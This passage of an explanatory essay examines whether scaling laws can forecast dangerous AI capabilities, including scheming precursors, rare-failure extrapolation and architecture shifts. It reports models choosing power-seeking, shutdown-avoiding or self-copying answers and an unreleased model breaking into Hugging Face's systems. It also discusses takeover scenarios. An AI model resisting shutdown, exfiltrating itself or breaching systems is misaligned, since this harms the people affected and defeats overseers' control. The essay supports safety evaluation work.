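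One reason for the gap is that scheming depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. Precursors might work better for AI research, where Apollo thinks it still makes sense to separate inclinations from abilities. The analysis was also small and informal, and better precursor tests might be more reliable. Still, Apollo considers this level of reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing directly for the dangerous ability wherever possible.

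### Different risks rise at different rates

Another difficulty is that one trend may not stand for every risk. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied how the gap between two kinds of test changes with scale. They assumed that the error on each test falls as a power of compute C, so the ratio of the two errors is also a power law:

E₁/E₂ = γ × C^(Δβ)

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two scaling exponents. If Δβ is negative, the error on the first test falls faster than the error on the second. If Δβ is zero, the ratio stays the same as models grow.

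Held and colleagues trained 255 transformers using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each, 85 on each of three collections of text. They tested the models on 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour, grouped into five kinds: self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction). For each kind, they measured the average probability each model gave to the risky answer.

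The probability rose with compute for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For the other two it stayed almost flat or fell. The changes below are in percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute:

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | +0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web and synthetic text) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

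A forecaster who averaged all five kinds would have missed this split. The size of the effect also depended on the training data. The flat lines give little reassurance about scheming. These models were tiny by current standards, and training Llama 3's flagship took 380,000 times as much compute as training the largest of them. They also hadn't gone through RL, and choosing a risky answer to a question is very different from carrying out a plan. At most, the results suggest that pretraining on more text alone doesn't produce scheming at this scale.

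Evaluators who write their own dangerous-capability tests can choose a format that makes forecasting easier, at least for multiple-choice questions. In the same experiments, compute explained only 28% of the variation in models' loss on MMLU when they answered by choosing a letter. When Held and colleagues scored the text of each answer without showing the options, compute explained 68%, but the best model's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. With a mixed format, which showed the lettered options and scored the letter and text together, compute explained 61% and the best model's accuracy was 81.3%.

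### Forecasting rare failures

A model can pass every test before release and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%, yet a test with a thousand requests would almost certainly find none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to predict these failures from a small sample of requests.

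They began with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurably above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger sample is likely to contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. They converted each probability to a score,

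ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as the score increases:

log(share of queries above ψ) ≈ b − kψ

The constants b and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest scores in the sample. Among n queries, the worst should be roughly the one that only 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives (log n + b)/k, and converting back to a probability gives

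−log p_worst ≈ A × n^(−1/k)

where A = e^(−b/k). This has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but the number of queries takes the place of training compute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a probability p of one in 10,000 of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, bring it to about 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst query in the test.

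Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one comparison that used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

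The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's parameters elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's choices on such questions may differ from its behaviour in real work.

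The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, far short of the billions of queries that popular models receive. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so the worst real query could be much more effective than forecast.

This kind of forecast can help a developer decide how much margin a finished model needs before release. It can't predict what a larger model will do, because b and k describe one fixed model and the formula has no term for training compute. More training or new safeguards could change both constants. A developer could perhaps measure the constants in several models of one family and extrapolate the trend, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

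## The case that a new architecture voids the forecast

A safety margin measured in compute works only if extra compute keeps adding ability at about the rate the developer has seen before. Forecasts from small runs depend on the same thing. The argument that a new architecture breaks this link has four steps:

1. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to runs of one recipe.
2. The constants in the law are facts about that recipe.
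3. Nobody can work out another recipe's constants from the fit.
4. So the forecast does not carry over to a model built with another recipe.

The reasoning holds, but it shows only that the forecast has lost its support, not that the forecast is wrong. The argument also applies to every change of recipe, however small, and some changes hardly matter. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their transformers a great deal with little effect on the loss. Meta's accuracy forecast for Llama 3 was good even though it drew partly on older models with different data and a different tokenizer. But a forecaster can't tell from the old law whether a new architecture will be a minor change or a major one.

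The irreducible loss E might be the one constant that stays the same under a new architecture, because it is supposed to depend on the text and not on the model. But E is estimated in the same fit as the other constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues got a different value just by redoing the fit on the same models. An architecture that can use more of the preceding text may also have a lower E, because the extra context makes the next word less uncertain.

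A forecast based on the old architecture will also tend to be too low, because developers mostly adopt a new one when it gets better results from the same compute. For dangerous capabilities, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Developers adopt some architectures because they are cheaper to run, and in those cases the forecast could be too high or too low.

### The constants change

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers and got a separate scaling curve for each, so a forecaster who knew only the LSTM curve would have underestimated how well a large transformer would perform.

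Two architectures can perform equally well in small models and still diverge at larger scale. In an invented example, the irreducible loss is 1.7, and an old and a new architecture both reach a loss of 2.7 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the old architecture's reducible loss but cuts the new one's to a third. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the old architecture reaches 1.95 and the new one 1.81, and the old one would need about 220 times as much compute to reach 1.81. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the runs at 10²⁰ FLOP alone.

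A new training method can similarly change the slope of a trend, as reasoning models did on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined.

### The inputs lose their meaning

A formula is also useless if the forecaster has nothing valid to put into it. A new tokenizer causes the mildest form of this problem, because measuring loss per byte mostly corrects for it. A new training objective is harder to handle. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss measures a different task from predicting the next word, so it would not be a valid input to a law fitted to next-word predictors.

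Some systems have no pretraining loss, so the first step of a two-step forecast is impossible for them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started from random play and learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without predicting any text.

Forecasters can often work around the problem by using measures other than loss. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to compute, Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores, and anyone with the data could plot AlphaZero's playing strength against its training compute. These methods would still need new constants for a new architecture, but their inputs would measure the same things as before. A system that kept learning while people used it would be harder to forecast, because its training would have no end point at which to total the compute and run the test.

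### No weaker models come first

A new kind of AI might also become dangerous with so little compute that no series of weaker models precedes it, which would leave forecasters with no trend to extend.

Safety frameworks usually assume that evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) question this and list seven assumptions behind forecasts based on precursors. For example, the precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the two must be far enough apart in compute for a test to fall between them. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable, including changes of architecture.

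Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers have to report honestly, but they currently see no rigorous way to justify the assumptions about precursors and the gap. Forecasters could earn some trust with a good record, but they may not have many generations of models to build one before the dangerous models arrive, and a new algorithm could disrupt the forecasts anyway.

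*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how testing for a precursor ability could fail to warn of a dangerous one. If the gap between them is smaller than expected, models may go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. The two abilities may also appear together, perhaps because a single underlying improvement produces both. A fundamental breakthrough could also bypass the expected sequence.

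This argument is mainly about the burden of proof. Barnett and Thiergart show that nobody has established that precursors will be present, which is weaker than showing they will be missing, and they want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Apollo's later finding that precursor tests only weakly predicted scheming, even without a change of paradigm, supports their doubts. The forecasting record has improved since 2024, but nearly all the successes involve models much like those used to fit the forecasts.

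Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects someone eventually to discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and doubts that language models will ever fully match it. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. He argues that it can't be hugely complicated, because its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, yet that design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.

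Byrnes guesses that training a system of this kind to human level would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the brain-like system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than Marin used to train its largest Delphi model.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and for most of its development it would seem pointless compared with an ordinary chatbot. By the time it could do impressive work, its developers would already have solved most of the hard problems. He thinks that getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He estimates that the whole transition from "seemingly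 irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less, and wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

The brain shows that a very different kind of learner is possible, but not that researchers will find one soon. The compute estimate also depends on Byrnes's own views about which of the brain's calculations matter. Children are less capable than adults for years, so a brain-like system should pass through weaker stages too. Evaluators could test those stages, but if training took a couple of weeks, as Byrnes expects, they might have hardly any time to act on the results.

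In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in February 2026, Byrnes concedes that language models have become more capable than he would have guessed. He has stopped saying that they will plateau, but he still thinks they struggle more the further they get from their training data. The new mathematics that AI systems have produced since the interview counts against this, although proofs are unusually easy to check. His warning about forecasts doesn't really depend on that limitation, because a much more efficient architecture would make the old scaling laws irrelevant even if language models kept improving.

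### Fitting a new law

The obvious reply is that a developer with a new architecture can train small versions of it, fit a new scaling law and forecast the large model as before. The developer has commercial reasons to do this anyway, because it needs small runs to choose the size and settings of an expensive large one. On this view, it lacks a forecast only until it has fitted the new law.

The computing itself doesn't have to take long. A ladder of small models like the one from Bhagia and colleagues takes 1% of the compute of the full run, so a developer planning a 100-day run could train the ladder in about a day on the same machines.

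Tuning could take much longer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed hundreds of trial settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law. Nobody knows the good settings for a new architecture, so poor tuning may make the design look worse than it is in an early fit, and the forecast would then be too low. The developer also has to recheck how loss relates to ability, since that relationship seems to transfer badly between model families.

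Refitting also requires a settled recipe, because a team that changes its design every few weeks keeps invalidating its own fits. Outsiders usually can't refit, and a company may not even tell them that the architecture has changed.

Existing hardware could shorten the time between small models of a new architecture and large ones. Language models took years to grow partly because companies had to build the data centres for them. A new architecture that ran well on the same chips could use those data centres immediately. In a hypothetical example where the compute available for one run grows fourfold each year, going from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP takes between six and seven years. A company that already owned the hardware could do it in two consecutive runs.

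Reinforcement learning (RL) may have gone through a mild version of this. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, published in early 2026, the length of task that models could handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending, because companies could expand RL much faster than their total compute only while that share was small.

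Spare hardware also helps a careful developer finish the small runs sooner, so in most cases the delay is partly a choice. A company in a race might skip some of the small runs, or not test the resulting models for dangerous capabilities. Refitting would be hardest in the scenario Byrnes describes. If 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough for a dangerous system, a run that a leading developer would now consider a small experiment could itself produce one.

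### Whether weak versions come first

Small versions help a forecaster only if they can already do something. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a well-known reason to expect that they can in a 2018 essay on how suddenly AI might transform the world. He argued that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one that would still be extremely useful.

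Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate the economic version of this argument. Christiano reasoned that if it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform the world. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with British economic output, which followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

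Human evolution is the standard counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and much the same biological machinery, but far less than a third of our technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas people building AI will be trying to make it useful, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replies that people are imperfect optimisers too, and may take a long time to notice a big breakthrough while its unused potential builds up.

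Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accepts that precursors will exist but doubts that they will come early enough or have enough effect to matter. He points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. His other example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. Its precursor, an almost critical pile, came only about an hour before it.

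That hour mattered because chain reactions compound. Each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, a population with *k* = 0.999 has almost vanished, while one with *k* = 1.001 is about 22,000 times its original size. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, with mediocre self-improvers appearing perhaps a month before great ones.

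The reactor example is less discouraging for forecasters than it sounds, because Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer would make it critical. The power output changed abruptly, but *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, rose smoothly, and the physicists knew from theory what to measure. AI researchers have no comparable theory for a new architecture. The closest they have is the link between accuracy on single tokens and accuracy on whole answers.

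Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect weaker versions to exist, especially if many companies are working on similar designs. It is less convincing for a design that only one small group is pursuing. Forecasters also need several models trained with the same recipe over a wide enough range of compute to fit a scaling law, and someone has to test those models before the next one is trained. A single slightly weaker model finished a week earlier would satisfy Christiano's claim, but it would not give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

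### Testing the finished model

A new architecture doesn't void tests of a model that already exists, because evaluators don't need a scaling law to run them. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, it has that ability, no matter how its developer trained it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests can establish such lower bounds on what a model can do.

Skeptics of these forecasts deny that tests can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A new architecture would probably make this problem worse for a while, because evaluators would have little practice at drawing out the abilities of models that use it.

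Testing a model after training can also come too late. If the main danger is that people will misuse the model, the developer can test it and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use. The test itself can go wrong too, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

Developers can get earlier evidence by pausing a training run to test the partly trained model, which requires neither a scaling law nor a weaker predecessor. This would be less reassuring for the kind of system Byrnes expects, because a model that keeps learning might fail a hacking test and later work out how to pass it. Evaluators would have to keep repeating the test for as long as the model was running.

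## Whether a new architecture shifts the scaling curve or changes its slope

A change in architecture makes old forecasts unreliable, but a developer may be able to correct them with little compute. Suppose a new architecture needs a fifth of the compute to reach any given loss. The developer could discover this by comparing a few small models of each kind, and could then adjust every forecast from the old curve by a factor of five in compute. If the advantage grows with scale, this correction would be too small for large models, and the error would grow the further the developer extrapolates.

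The compute-equivalent gain covers both cases. Suppose the two architectures have the same irreducible loss E and follow

old: L − E = A₁ × C^(−a₁)

new: L − E = A₂ × C^(−a₂)

Let G be the gain, so that a new model trained with compute C matches an old one trained with G × C. Setting the two losses equal gives

G = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, so the gain is the same at every scale and the two lines are parallel on a log-log plot of reducible loss. If a₂ is larger than a₁, the gain grows as a power of compute and the lines spread apart. Researchers call such a method scale-dependent. It may do worse than the old method in small models and better in large ones.

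### Transformers against LSTMs

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, using the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each amount of compute.

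The scaling exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. According to these fits, a transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to get from a loss of 5.3 to a loss of 4.4, and an LSTM needs nearly 100 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows along the way:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain | Error from assuming 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times | None |
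| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times | 3.7 times |
| Compute levels of 2017 | About 77 times | 9.7 times |

A forecaster who had compared the architectures only at the first loss would have overestimated the compute the transformer needed to reach the second by a factor of 3.7. That error would be serious for safety, because Anthropic's old safety margin allowed for a misjudgement of only a factor of 1.5.

Most later refinements had little effect on the slope, as did changing the optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, including newer ways of encoding word order and keeping the network's internal values in a stable range. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and they treat the gain from these refinements as the same at every scale. If the small gap between the exponents were real, though, the modern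 transformer's advantage would roughly double as compute grew by seven orders of magnitude.

The refinements also improved efficiency less in combination than their separate gains implied. Multiplying the gains from individual tests predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the original. A forecaster who multiplies published gains for several improvements will probably overestimate their combined effect.

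### How far to trust the difference in slope

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, all the changes they considered together made training 3,360 times as efficient as with LSTMs. Two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier statistical study of published models had estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times since 2012, so the extrapolation explains much of the improvement but not all.

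That extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold gain seems to depend on a short extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs almost 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10¹⁷ by the 6ND estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the longer extrapolation heroic and notes that the scale-dependence might change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

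The LSTMs may also have been weaker than they could have been. Training corrections could reach back through only 32 tokens in the LSTMs, compared with 128 in the transformers. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, giving each LSTM a single layer was a reasonable choice, since two-layer versions did worse at every size and had a flatter curve. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech models that found a steeper curve for transformers.

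The evidence for a change of slope is therefore fairly good at small scale, but the size of the advantage at modern scale is very uncertain. That uncertainty matters to forecasters almost as much as the slope. Someone who had run these experiments in 2017 would have known that transformers' advantage grew with scale, but not whether they would become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient.

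### Studies that found the same slope

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that changing the architecture does not change the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, two kinds of model that process text word by word but differ in internal structure. As the amount of training data grew, the loss of both fell with almost exactly the same exponent, about 0.066. Two quite different speech recognition systems also shared an exponent, of about 0.30. The researchers wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

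Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached a similar conclusion for machine translation. They trained a standard translation transformer, a hybrid that read the source text with a transformer and wrote the translation with an LSTM, and a transformer built like the GPT models. Each had about 300 million parameters. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three as the number of training examples grew. When data is the main limit, the extra data needed to make up for a worse architecture is

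(α₁/α₂)^(1/p)

where α₁ and α₂ are the multiplying constants in the two architectures' laws and p is the shared exponent. For the hybrid and the standard transformer, this comes to about 8% more data, whatever loss the developer wants to reach.

Both studies contradict Gundlach and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks with each other and tested no transformers. Bansal and colleagues tested a hybrid that was half transformer. They also warned that they didn't expect their finding to hold universally, and didn't know whether it applied to very different architectures.

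Both studies also measured how loss falls with data, not compute, and two architectures can have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute. In Hestness and colleagues' results, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs improved equally fast with data, but the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four. Since compute is roughly proportional to size times data, their exponents for compute would be about 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is small, but a design that made much worse use of extra parameters could have a clearly flatter compute curve while learning equally well from extra data.

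### When the ranking changes with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures by training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The slopes differed greatly, and the ordinary transformer had the best one, although it was not always the best model at a given size. These are the losses of four of the designs after pretraining:

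| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | Not reported |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, narrowly beat the ordinary transformer at the smallest size but lost at every larger size. Lightweight convolutions, which combine each token mainly with its neighbours, were only 0.03 behind the transformer in the tiny models, with almost the same compute, but 0.26 behind in the largest. A developer who tested only the tiny models would have seen almost no difference between these three designs. The Performer, which approximates the transformer's attention using less compute, started behind and improved more slowly as it grew.

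Pretraining loss was also a poor predictor of how well some architectures would do on downstream tasks. The largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens its internal representation of the text from layer to layer, had the same pretraining loss as the "Large" ordinary transformer, 1.61. After the same fine-tuning, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. A developer who refitted the loss curve for the new architecture but kept the ordinary transformer's relationship between loss and score would have overestimated the new architecture's score by about 10 points.

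Some of the differences in slope may come from poor tuning. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so they did not compare the architectures at their best use of compute. Some designs were also hard to enlarge in the usual way. The largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a higher loss than the next size down, and Tay and colleagues advised against treating that result as representative. The reversals are still a good reason to compare architectures at several sizes.

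### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, which developers now use widely, provide a more recent test. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many small networks, called experts, so the model can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" transformer without needing more compute per token.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models. They assumed a constant compute-efficiency gain of about 2x, based on earlier studies, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain that grows with scale. The Ant Group team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much compute a dense model would need to match each mixture-of-experts model. The gain rose as a power of the compute budget, and it also rose as the share of experts used for each token fell.

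They then used the fitted law to predict a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time and has a training budget of 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on downstream tasks, using about a seventh of the compute.

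This is encouraging for forecasters because the gain changed with scale but was still predictable once researchers had measured how it changed. But one correct prediction doesn't show that the gain will keep growing at much larger scales. Tian and colleagues also used a power law without an irreducible loss term, which could distort a longer extrapolation. In theory, adding experts need not steepen the curve. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses when adding them mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged.

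How fast progress looks also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the models get bigger, while their gain over dense transformers is assumed to be a constant factor of 2 and so doesn't grow. A forecaster who projects "algorithmic progress" from an old baseline may be counting the benefits of larger compute budgets as new discoveries.

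### A wrong slope without a new architecture

Extrapolation can go wrong in the same way when the architecture stays the same. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues got this division wrong for large models. In their rule, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data only to the power 0.27, so ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' correction, both grow about 3.2 times.

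The two rules nearly agree at small budgets. The table compares Kaplan's rule with the usual summary of Hoffmann's, 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many times more compute Kaplan's rule needs to reach the same loss, calculated with the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | 20 tokens per parameter | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
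| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.9 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens | 1.1 times |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 9 billion parameters, 183 billion tokens | 2.2 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 139 billion tokens | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 7.8 times |

Gundlach and colleagues made a similar calculation with Hoffmann's original constants and found a somewhat larger penalty, 3.7 times at 2023 compute levels. They count the correction as scale-dependent progress, although it changed neither the network nor the data. The two curves first approach each other and then separate, so the correction doesn't simply change the exponent either. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

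The error came from details that seem minor in small models. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's models were too small, and the parameter count left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a big one, so leaving them out bends the trend. Kaplan and colleagues also used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, for runs of every length. A team measuring the slope of a new architecture could make similar mistakes and might not notice until it trained a large model.

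Hoffmann's rule assumes that developers can always get more text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when the dataset is fixed and the compute budget keeps growing. With 5 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter stops at 250 billion parameters. The paper's law keeps adding parameters, spread over several models that make predictions together, and repeats the data more often. At 10²⁹ FLOP, it gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's rule. That figure is an enormous extrapolation, and the history of Kaplan's rule is a reason to treat it cautiously.

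### Gains from better data

Architecture may not be the largest source of change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to heavily filtered text from the whole web. Because losses are hard to compare across datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

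At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newer model recipes gave 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's author guesses that current progress is around 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but that figure also includes post-training. Part of the difference could come from methods that only help at larger scales.

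The small contribution from model recipes fits what Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison left out the one architecture change that clearly altered the slope. They also point out that many changes to the model made it possible to train with more compute, for example by keeping long runs stable. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

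The gain from data may not carry over to large models either. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering, but Patel and Han suspect that large ones can learn from almost any text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to train on it many times. If Patel and Han are right, a forecaster who applied the factor of 12 to a frontier model would predict too much progress, the opposite of the error with LSTMs and transformers.

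Data can also change the slope. Bansal and colleagues found that filtering their text or adding random errors hardly affected the exponent, but replacing human translations with machine-generated ones lowered it from about 0.27 to 0.20. When data is the main limit, halving the loss then takes about 32 times as much data instead of 13. Generating the translations with a better model improved the constants but did not restore the exponent. Their translation systems were much weaker than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about modern synthetic text, but developers should still check the slope again after a large change in data.

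### Measuring the gain at two scales

A company can find out whether its new methods are scale-dependent by measuring their gain more than once. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes two ways to calculate the gain. In its hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

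The natural way to calculate the gain is to start from the new model. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the gain is about 3.3. The company can also start from the 2025 budget and measure how well the 2026 methods do with it. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5. The two figures would be the same if the new methods gave the same gain at every scale.

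Davidson uses the comparison to ask whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more training compute. Only the second figure matters in that situation, because the new methods can't benefit from a larger budget. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for budgets to grow much, so the two figures would usually be close.

The same two figures would help a forecaster. In the example, tripling the compute raises the gain by a third, so each tenfold increase would multiply it by about 1.8. A model with 100 times the 2025 budget would then have a gain of about 8 rather than 2.5. A real estimate would need more than two points, because a small error in either gain would greatly change the projection. The gain could also shrink with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale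 but not at large scale.

Developers could estimate the slope for a new architecture from their usual small runs with modest extra compute, but outsiders mostly can't. Davidson and James Tillman argue in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) for making such data public, because AI companies hold the figures that would settle these questions. The most useful disclosure for an evaluator would be the gain at two or more widely separated compute budgets, along with the test used to measure it.

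## Whether pretraining loss still predicts capability once reinforcement learning is added

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in 2024, kept the transformer architecture but used much more RL. Reasoning models are therefore a natural test of whether pretraining loss still predicts capability after a change of training method. For two years outsiders couldn't run this test, because companies kept their losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own figures in December.

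### Equal loss, unequal ability

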